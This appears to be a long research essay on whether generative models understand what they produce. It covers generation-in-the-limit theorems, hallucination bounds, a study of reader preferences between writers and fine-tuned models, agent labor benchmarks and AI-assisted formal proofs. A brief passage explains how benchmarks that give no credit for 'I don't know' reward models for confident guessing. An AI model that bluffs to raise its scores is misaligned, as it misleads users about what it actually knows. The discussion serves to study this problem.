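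Suppose the list starts with all integers, then the integers from 0 upward, then those from −1 upward, and so on. If the smallest number seen so far is −7 and the learner has got far enough down the list, the last critical language is the integers from −7 upward, because all later languages are larger. If K is all the integers, the learner therefore goes through an endless series of wrong languages, but every number it outputs is still valid.

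The theorem separates generating from identifying, but identifying is only a rough stand-in for understanding. The learner has a lot of information about the candidate languages, since it can check whether any string belongs to any of them and uses those checks to work out which ones lie inside others. It lacks the information to tell which candidate is the true one, and in the integer example no amount of insight could supply that. A mathematician who had seen the numbers from −7 to 40 couldn't say whether −8 belonged to the language, but that wouldn't mean she didn't understand integers.

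Learning to tell valid strings from invalid ones is closer to a test of understanding than generating valid ones is. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) shows that for some lists of possible languages, a learner can generate valid strings but can't learn to predict which strings are valid. For other lists, it can learn to predict this, but no fixed number of examples is enough to ensure that it generates valid strings.

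### Covering the whole language

The rule "largest number seen, plus one" never produces a number below the first example. If K is all the integers and the adversary starts with 0, the learner will never output −1. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed a similar weakness in their general method, which may draw its outputs from thinner and thinner subsets of K. They compared this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few of the kinds of output it should. They left open whether any method could produce valid strings with breadth, meaning that its outputs represent the full range of the language.

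For most lists the answer is no. A generator achieves exact breadth if the strings it could output eventually match the unseen strings of K exactly. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that this is as hard as identifying K for any generator whose possible outputs an algorithm can check. Models that write one token at a time meet this condition. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by the same researchers, removed the condition and showed that exact breadth is possible only for lists that meet Angluin's requirement. Intuitively, a generator that can produce every unseen string of K and nothing else has in effect specified K, since its outputs can't exactly match two different languages. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) independently proved that validity and breadth conflict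 for some lists of regular languages.

Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings helps in some cases. Suppose K is either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. No learner can identify K in the limit, but a generator that, after t examples, produces only numbers above t will eventually pass the missing number, and it leaves out only finitely many others. The allowance doesn't help with the integer example, because "all integers" and "from −7 upward" differ by infinitely many numbers. It doesn't help with the list of all regular languages either.

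Examples of invalid strings help much more. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that breadth is possible for every countable list if the learner also sees strings labelled as outside K. In the integer example, a learner that has seen −3 labelled valid and −4 labelled invalid can identify exactly where the language starts. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could help language models in the same way. The theorem assumes that every invalid string eventually appears with a correct label, but preference training and verifiable rewards mark only outputs that the model has produced, and human raters often miss errors.

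A generator with full breadth may still write badly, because the definition counts each string as valid or invalid and doesn't rank a brilliant sentence above a dull one. Users also want text that answers a particular request. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to prompts, where the learner has to continue a given opening. This is still possible for every countable list of languages, provided that every language on the list has arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. But a story that meets the request and repeats itself for 20 pages could satisfy the definition, so the theorem doesn't explain why people rate some models' stories highly.

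### How many examples and how much memory

A guarantee "in the limit" puts no bound on how many examples a learner may need before it stops making mistakes. Arenas and colleagues asked how many different examples are enough for finite lists of languages, where such a number always exists. If two languages share exactly 1,000 strings, the adversary can show those 1,000 first. Any new string then belongs to at most one of the two languages, so the learner may be wrong. After 1,001 different examples, only one language still fits, and the learner can be sure of avoiding further mistakes.

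The required number of examples can be enormous. For regular languages over an alphabet of a letters, each recognised by a machine with at most s states, a list of k languages needs at most a^(s^k) examples. With two letters, ten states and three languages, this limit is 2^1000, or about 10^301. Arenas and colleagues also constructed lists for which the requirement grows about this fast. For context-free languages, which include the nested structures of programming languages, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number from the grammars of two languages. Given any program, the researchers can build two grammars that share exactly 2^t strings if the program halts after t steps. An algorithm that computed such a number could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

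These are worst cases, and in the integer case one example is enough. The paper doesn't imply that English is a hard case. But the results limit what the original theorem can explain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that generation doesn't fundamentally require statistical regularities in the examples. That may be true in the limit, but a language model trained on finite text must benefit from some structure in the text or in the model that the theorem doesn't assume.

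Their method also stores every example, but people and language models don't retain everything they learn from. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that see one example at a time and remember nothing. Valid generation remains possible for every countable list if no example repeats forever and the generator outputs an infinite set of strings rather than a single string. In the integer example, a generator that sees x can output the set of all integers above x. If it had to output a single number, it couldn't tell whether the adversary had already shown that number.

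Forgetting does much more damage to breadth. The researchers measured the fraction of K that the output set covers, so that the even numbers, for instance, cover half of the positive whole numbers. For a list of k languages, the best fraction that a generator without memory can be sure of reaching again and again is

1 / C(k − 1, ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is 1/6 for five languages and 1/126 for ten. Remembering the most recent examples, however many, doesn't improve the guarantee, because the adversary can fill the gaps between informative examples with uninformative ones. Storing three examples of the generator's own choice raises the guarantee for ten languages to at least 1/20. For infinite lists, Kleinberg and colleagues found that none of these kinds of limited memory can guarantee any positive fraction.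 Identification suffers too, since a learner that remembers only its last guess can fail on a list of just three languages.

### When generating is at least as hard as checking

In the results so far, the learner could restrict itself to safe strings. Pretraining instead trains a language model to match the probabilities of its training text. For such models, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to conflict with the earlier ones. It relates a model's error rate when generating text to its error rate when telling valid strings from invalid ones.

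Their set-up has a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings V and errors E. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the model has its own distribution q. The model's generation error, err, is the probability that it outputs a string in E. To turn the model into a classifier, the researchers label a string valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then imagine testing this classifier on a mixture in which half the strings come from p and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. If err_iiv is its error rate on this "Is-It-Valid" test, then

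err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when invalid strings far outnumber valid ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probabilities that p and q give to the strings the classifier labels valid. Minimizing cross-entropy tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave these strings too much or too little total probability could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities.

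The proof is short. Because the test is half valid strings and half errors, twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of training text it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model outputs an accepted error. The share of training text rejected is within δ of the probability that the model outputs a rejected string. Rejected strings are either errors, which count towards err, or valid strings, which have a probability of at most 1/|E| each and so at most |V|/|E| in total. Adding these up gives the bound.

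Birthdays are a good example because there is no pattern a model can use to work them out. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability is just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which is right for the errors but wrong for the true date, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

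Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version for facts of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their result predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once matters because it is a good estimate of how many facts of the same kind are missing from the data.

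Errors can also come from a model that is too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model makes the same prediction for both sentences and will be wrong at least half the time on average.

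The result is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's because a generator that produces only safe strings is badly calibrated. Suppose the training text answers a birthday question correctly 90% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error. It gives that answer a probability of 100%, while the training text gives it 10%, so δ is 0.9. Its classifier accepts only that answer and wrongly rejects the true date, which makes err_iiv 0.45. Twice 0.45 minus 0.9 is zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors. The rule "largest number seen, plus one" avoids errors in the same way, by putting all its probability on one string when the examples are spread over many. In both settings, a generator can avoid invalid strings by not matching the full range of the text.

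Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that errors are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage and less so after reinforcement learning. Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know". But nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for that response, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model to guess.

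The bound is also evidence against a strong version of the generative AI paradox. Suppose a well-calibrated model makes errors in 4% of its outputs, and there are 100 possible errors for every valid string. Then the classifier built from its probabilities is wrong at most 2.5% of the time. So a model that matches its training text and rarely generates errors must contain information that separates valid strings from typical invalid ones. However, the invalid strings in this test are random errors, and a model could reject nearly all of them and still fail on hard negatives, which are only subtly different from the right answer. The classifier also reads the model's probabilities directly, and a model may not use that information when asked which of two answers is right.

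## How generated work compares with human work

The theorems above can't be used to rank two valid texts. People who receive finished work usually judge it in one of two other ways. They choose which of two pieces they like better, ideally without knowing who made them, or they check whether the work does its job, as when a client tests whether a building plan is usable. Models now do well by both standards. But a reader can like a text for its style alone, so a reader's preference is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct proof.

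### Writing in another author's style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with three language models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers came from leading US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

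Writers and models imitated each author from the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of the new passage's content, based on a real passage by that author. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts, and the researchers paired each one with a model's excerpt. Readers saw the pairs without labels and chose either the better-written excerpt or, with the author's real passage beside them, the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

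For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, with a separate model for each. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained each model to produce the passages from their summaries. They left out the passages the test was based on.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Share choosing the model | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Share choosing the model |
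|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the model, and one below 1 favours the human writer. These ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they are, because Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that readers choose the model's excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. With only two options, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the model 74% of the time, the model's odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, the human writer's are about 0.35, and the ratio is about 8. The table's percentages for prompted models come from reversing this calculation, and those for fine-tuned models are the paper's own estimates.

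MFA-trained readers chose text from prompted models only a little more than a quarter of the time. After fine-tuning, they preferred the model's text, clearly for style and narrowly for quality (the confidence interval for quality runs from about 52% to 63%). General readers slightly preferred even the prompted models' prose to the writers', but they hardly agreed with one another about which excerpt in a pair was better written. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the prompted excerpts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers.

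### Why this is a test of distribution matching

This kind of fine-tuning makes an author's actual passages more probable under the model, given a summary of their content. No rater or automatic check rewarded the model for good drafts. The comparison therefore tests fairly directly whether matching the distribution of skilled writing is enough to produce text that skilled readers prefer, and it was enough for short passages when the content was supplied.

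The prompted models had probably been pretrained on many of the same books, and their prompts included 20 excerpts, but their prose still had a recognisable style. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers tended to reject the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, while general readers were much less sensitive to this. The density of clichés explained about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the MFA-trained readers' choices before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore helped partly by removing a style that these readers tended to reject. That style may come from preference training, but the experiment didn't test this.

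In 28 of the 30 cases, readers chose the model's excerpt for quality more than half the time, and their preference for the model showed almost no relation to how much the author had published. Training costs ranged from $25 to $276 per author, which implies that the largest body of work was about twelve times the size of the smallest. The weak relation is what one would expect if the model was mainly picking up voice, because an author's voice is on every page. The models that imitated ChatGPT picked up its format in the same way. Extra books might have helped more with a deeper grasp of an author's concerns, but GPT-4o probably knew these authors already, so a few books may have been enough for that too.

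### What the comparison leaves open

If one token in 1,000 depends on comprehension, as assumed earlier, a 450-word excerpt (about 600 tokens) would contain fewer than one such token on average, and a model that guessed would usually go undetected. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time couldn't keep a narrative coherent over thousands of words without human help.

The prompts also contained many of the decisions that a writer must understand a story to make. The one for Ottessa Moshfegh specified that the narrator buys a television and video recorder to record the news of the September 11 attacks, keeps watching a woman leap from the North Tower, and admires the woman, who resembles her lost friend. It also described the narrator's mixture of awe and loss. The model and the MFA writers did not have to work out, as Moshfegh did, that her novel needed this scene.

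In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) reply that a summary leaves most of the literary work undone. A passage in the style of Marilynne Robinson depends on the order of its clauses and its movement between concrete images and reflection, which a writer has to judge sentence by sentence. This is a fair argument that the task is difficult. But next-token prediction trains sentence-level choices most, so success at them is weak evidence that a model could plan the story.

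The comparison between the writers and the fine-tuned models was also unequal. Each model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 excerpts plus whatever they had read before. The writers were imitating someone else's voice for $75 an excerpt, and one later described the task as paid labour under time constraints, although the researchers had set no time limit. In a pair printed in the companion paper, the human text has "status" where the writer evidently meant "statue". Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, so the reversal among expert readers is based on 30 generated passages.

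Fine-tuned models imitate well-known authors better than skilled writers do in passages of this length. This doesn't show that the models write as well as those authors, whose work created the distribution that the models matched. Nobody compared the generated passages with the authors' originals, because readers might have recognised the originals or looked them up.

### The readers' reasons

In the companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed readers' explanations for their choices. They used 131 general readers and decided each pair by majority vote, so their percentages differ from those above. Expert majorities preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of the pairs with a prompted model and the model's excerpt in 62% of the pairs with a fine-tuned model.

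General readers often chose the excerpt that flowed better or was easier to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The experts quoted lines and explained what the imagery or point of view contributed to the passage. Sometimes two experts independently criticised the same flaw. Their preference for the fine-tuned text is therefore harder to dismiss as a liking for polish.

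After the evaluation, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases where they or other experts had preferred the model. One writer admitted to looking "primarily for just readability". Another had heard that AI worked from clichés, but now described the author of these passages as "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony". This writer inferred understanding from good output, as people usually do with each other. A third, who had praised the grammar and structure of generated passages, thought it made sense that a model trained on so much of an author's work would pick up such patterns.

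Several writers lost confidence in their own judgement. One expected to start running students' work through AI detectors, which wouldn't help much if a student used a fine-tuned model. Others valued writing for what it does for the writer. One called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a reader can't observe in the finished text.

### Poems, pictures and songs

An earlier study of poetry found a similar result with a much weaker model. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first poems it wrote instead of choosing the best. Non-expert readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the generated poems higher on average. Porter and Machery suggest that the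 generated poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. General readers in the prose study also liked text that was easy to follow.

In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) asked about 11,000 people which of 50 images were AI-generated. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and the two images people liked best were both generated. But Alexander chose the images himself and left out generated ones with obvious faults, so the results apply to a generator's better pictures rather than its typical ones.

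The choice of human passages can also affect the comparison. In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz that paired human passages with AI versions of them. More than 86,000 readers took it, and according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% preferred the AI text. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes the newspaper as saying that AI chose each piece of strong human writing and then wrote its own version. The blogger, who chose the human text three times out of five, thought not all of the human samples were especially good. If the AI tended to choose passages it could rewrite well, the quiz would overstate its ability.

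In a survey published in November 2025 by the music streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. The test did not measure preference, and a listener who can't tell which song is generated may still like one of them more.

Style could account for most of the models' success in all these comparisons. A short poem or a single picture rarely establishes a fact that a later part could contradict. When a comparison holds the content fixed, as the prose study did, readers can judge little except style.

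### Work that a client has to accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps, on larger pieces of work. The agents were given real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Some agents delivered videos that were far too short, or drawings of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

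By November 2026 the best score was much higher. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These scores still depend on human judgement, and evaluators may miss a hidden fault in an attractive design, as raters did with the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But style is unlikely to explain an increase of this size. If a house changes between drawings, much as a story can be inconsistent about its characters' designs, a client who compares the drawings will notice. To complete such a project, an agent must keep many details consistent across several files, however it does so.

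The index doesn't provide a comparable human score. The freelancer's work sets the standard, so the freelancer succeeds on every project by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short of the first on some projects. The useful comparison with 41.3% would be how often that happens.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Style doesn't affect whether a computer-checked proof is accepted. Mathematicians write such proofs in a formal language, often Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any proof with a gap.

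On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below x grows no faster than about the square root of x, apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

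The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The formal statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false one.

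Checking the statement matters because a valid proof may prove something weaker than what was announced. In autumn 2026 OpenAI submitted for review an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined theory in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed it as a committee of outside experts in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on. No proof checker would catch this omission, and it makes it harder to tell how much of the reasoning was new.

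A readable argument and its Lean version may also fail to match. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a round-up of reactions, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another OpenAI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof released with that result doesn't correspond to the written one, so the check doesn't support the written argument, however convincing it looks.

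Human proofs can have the same weakness. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months, according to Torres. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. The draft was clear enough for an expert to study at length, whereas Alpöge's proof is correct but has no readable version. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

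The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could claim to understand such a document or be fully certain that it was correct. The certification a few hours later addressed correctness but not understanding. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put Alpöge's last. Other AI proofs have been easier to absorb. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes one, of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, that human experts had already unpacked by October.

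These complaints are about what people understand, which is a separate matter from whether the model understood its proof. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a common feeling among mathematicians that their real goal is human understanding, that proofs have always stood in for it, and that proofs generated without it lose that role. A model could in principle understand a proof that nobody has yet understood, but people would then have trouble confirming the model's understanding by reading the proof.

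With style ruled out, two other explanations could still weaken a correct proof as evidence of the model's ability, one of which is human guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can do together. Guidance explains less of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, because most came from a single prompt, Torres reports. But by mid-November many of them had not yet gone through the full set of checks.

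The other explanation is repetition. Chen, Huang and colleagues' work on coverage implies that a model can get past a step it usually fails by trying many times, if a checker rejects the failures. The finished proof looks the same as one from a system that got each step right on the first try, so its correctness is weak evidence of how reliable the model is on a single attempt.

Repetition can't supply the plan, however. A checker can establish that a step is valid but not that it is useful, and almost all valid steps lead nowhere useful. Something has to pick out the promising ones, and where the human gave only a single prompt, the model must have done most of the picking. Anthropic describes a related case in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but reached a different result about the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis. Claude offered to write the result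 up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work. Recognising that a by-product is worth reporting takes a judgement that no proof checker makes, although this account comes from the company that built the model.

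## Tests of whether models understand what they generate

The experiments in *The Generative AI Paradox* applied both selective and interrogative tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the leading image models of 2023.

### Writing an answer and picking one out

West and colleagues took 13 public datasets: three of conversations to continue, two of reading comprehension, one of news summaries, five of common-sense questions and two about how one statement bears on another. They turned each into two tasks. In the generative task, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer and crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the selective task, the model had to choose the right answer from several candidates. Each model attempted 500 examples per dataset.

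On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models did so on 7.

The human scores for writing came from the answers supplied with the datasets. In one item, Austin has a rough day at work, goes to a bar and has a drink, and the question is why he did this. The human answer was "Settle down". The model's answer explained in two sentences that he probably wanted to relax and escape the day's frustrations. When workers compared GPT-4's answers with the human ones, they often preferred GPT-4's, usually because they found them longer, more elegant and more informative. Workers who preferred the human answer tended to like its brevity. To beat people at generation, a model therefore had to beat the short answers in a dataset, which is easier than beating the MFA-trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues'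 experiment.

The human scores for choosing were harder to beat. West and colleagues hired 130 workers who had done best in a paid trial, had three of them answer each item, and used the majority's choice. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that scored 90% would then do better than a typical worker but still be counted as worse than humans.

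No single person did both tasks. West and colleagues never gave the margin ε a value, so a dataset could count even if the gap was narrow. With 500 examples, a score near 90% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a narrow gap could be due to chance.

They do answer one objection, that the models may have seen these public datasets during training. They expect this exposure to have helped with writing and choosing about equally. If anything, memorised answers should help more with choosing, where the model only has to recognise the right one, so the exposure doesn't explain the result.

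### When the wrong answers are nearly right

Multiple-choice tests can be easy if the wrong answers are obviously wrong. For the news summaries and for FaithDial, a dataset of conversations based on documents, West and colleagues made their own wrong answers at three levels of difficulty. An easy wrong answer was the correct response to a different document. A moderately difficult one was the correct response with up to two names or other details swapped for random ones.

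To make a hard negative, the researchers replaced up to two details in the source text with others of the same type from the same document, then had GPT-4 write a response to the altered version. Suppose an article about a decision by Leeds council also mentions Bradford. If the researchers replace "Leeds" with "Bradford" in a key sentence, GPT-4 will write a fluent summary that attributes the decision to Bradford.

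GPT-4 chose the right news summary 100% of the time against easy negatives but only 19% of the time against hard ones, while people remained consistently accurate. The difference was much smaller on FaithDial, and West and colleagues found that GPT-4 made most of its mistakes on long material. The contrast between easy and hard negatives fits the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which covers random errors but not subtle ones.

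However, 19% is a suspiciously low score. West and colleagues don't specify how many candidates there were, but if there were five or fewer, random guessing would score at least 20% on average, and GPT-4 would have done worse than chance. A model that couldn't tell the summaries apart should score about as well as guessing. A lower score suggests that something was drawing GPT-4 towards the wrong answers.

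One possible explanation is that GPT-4 favoured the style of the hard negatives, which it had written itself, over that of the right answers, which people had written. The crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's prose too. In that case GPT-4 was judging the summaries by the wrong standard, and might have done better if people had also written the hard negatives. It would still differ from the human readers, who saw the same candidates and mostly chose by the facts. But the figure would reflect a bias towards a certain kind of writing as well as a failure to understand the article.

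### Images made by one system and judged by another

For images, West and colleagues gave Midjourney, a commercial image generator, 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. Other models then chose which of two images matched a prompt, so guessing would score 50%. The hard negatives were images that a generator had produced from the same prompt but with a subtle mistake. These are fairer than the hard news summaries because both images in a pair were machine-made. In the table, OpenCLIP is the largest tested version of an open model that scores how well an image fits a caption.

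| Benchmark | Prompts Midjourney met | People choosing, hard pairs | OpenCLIP choosing, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (ordinary scenes) | 85% | 86% | 63% |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts, positions) | 80% | 99% | 71% |
| T2ICompBench (complex combinations) | 71% | 94% | 69% |
| DrawBench (rare words, long prompts) | 63% | 100% | 69% |

On easy pairs, where the wrong image came from a different prompt, people and OpenCLIP were both right almost every time. West and colleagues summarise OpenCLIP's accuracy as falling from 100% on easy pairs to about 69% on hard ones. The best of the eight models they tested reached 76% on one benchmark. Each benchmark had only 42 to 100 hard pairs, so OpenCLIP's score on DrawBench has a standard error of about 7 points. But the gap between OpenCLIP and people is too wide and consistent to be due to chance.

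The more serious problem, as with the paper's opening example, is that West and colleagues never tested Midjourney's understanding of images. They used separate systems to generate images and to answer questions about them, because the strongest image generators of the time couldn't answer questions and the strongest models that could weren't the best generators. Their result therefore shows that machines in 2023 were further ahead in making pictures than in reading them, but it doesn't establish that any one model could draw things it failed to understand.

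The scoring also helped Midjourney somewhat. Midjourney makes four images for each prompt, and the researchers counted a success if any of them matched, because users normally pick the best one. So in practice, a person does part of the selecting before the work counts as good.

West and colleagues didn't ask people to draw. They assumed that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style, which is surely true, but the scores in the table measure whether an image fits the prompt. Someone with no talent can draw three recognisable apples to the left of a cup, so on a benchmark about counts and positions, people might have drawn images that fit more than 80% of the prompts. Whether people generate worse than Midjourney depends on the measure, and the experiment judged Midjourney on correctness but people on style.

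### Questions about the model's own text

In the interrogative tests, the models answered questions about text they had just written. West and colleagues made these tests by reversing some of the tasks. For example, they gave GPT-4 a one-sentence news summary and had it write the article. If human checkers approved the article, GPT-4 then read it and chose the best summary from a list. Similarly, the models wrote the start of a conversation or the lead-up to an event and then chose what came next.

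Both models made frequent errors, and people who read the same texts did better. The design avoids two objections to the selective tests. The model can't have seen the article during training, because it just wrote the article, and the same model both generates the text and answers the questions. But the questions were still multiple-choice, with the same candidates as before, so any fault in those candidates could affect both sets of results.

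Human readers are a fairer comparison for GPT-4 than human authors, who West and colleagues assumed would do nearly perfectly. An author remembers what she meant, which gives her an advantage that has little to do with understanding. GPT-4 received the article it had written in a new prompt and had to read it as it would any other article.

West and colleagues also wrote questions by hand about a few of GPT-4's stories, looking for simple ones that it got wrong. Because they selected the examples for failure, the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. Some of the errors are also debatable. When asked how many times Bob, the architect, had sketched the friends' house, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions him doing so once. The story attributes years of sketching to all three friends and describes Bob sketching only one design, so the answer is defensible as a report of what the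 story mentions.

Contradictions are better evidence because they don't depend on how the researchers read the story. In another of GPT-4's stories, three friends find treasure and hand it over to the town. GPT-4 said a reader would expect the friends to tell the town authorities, but it also chose their decision to tell the authorities as the most surprising part of the story. In a third story, about scientists who build a spaceship, GPT-4 said they had studied blueprints before deciding to build the ship, and then said they had studied them because they were planning to build it.

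The equivalent test for images used 100 prompts and 1,871 questions about what Midjourney's pictures contained. Again, the models tested had not made the pictures. People agreed with the majority answer of three others 96% to 98% of the time. The best model on each benchmark was right 85% to 93% of the time, and Google's chatbot Bard only 56% to 74%, not counting pictures of people that it declined to discuss. West and colleagues were surprised that simpler models specialised in image questions came closer to human performance than the chatbots did.

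The language results were mixed. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for text that met exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with given words in given positions, it was often better at checking its output than at producing it.

### Whether the two abilities go together

If people need understanding to generate, their scores on the two should rise and fall together, and the link may be looser in a model. West and colleagues plotted generation scores against selection scores, with one point for each dataset. The human points had a steeper upward slope than those of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They concluded that generation and selection are more tightly linked in people.

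This is weak evidence. The human points combine two groups, the people who wrote the dataset's answers and the people who took the selective test, so the slope partly measures which datasets are hard for everyone. The plot also uses the hard negatives for the news summaries and FaithDial, so GPT-4's 13 points include the 19%. One extreme point among so few can flatten a slope considerably. A better test would give the same person or model both tasks on the same items.

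*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could answer questions and grade other models' answers. In December 2023, the researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answer 905 trivia questions. Each model then graded the other two models' answers and those of Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model. The graders had no answer key, and each used a marking scheme it had written itself. The researchers marked every answer by hand to check the grades.

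| Model | Own answers correct | Grades correct | Score if it had graded everything "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | about 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | about 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | about 71% |

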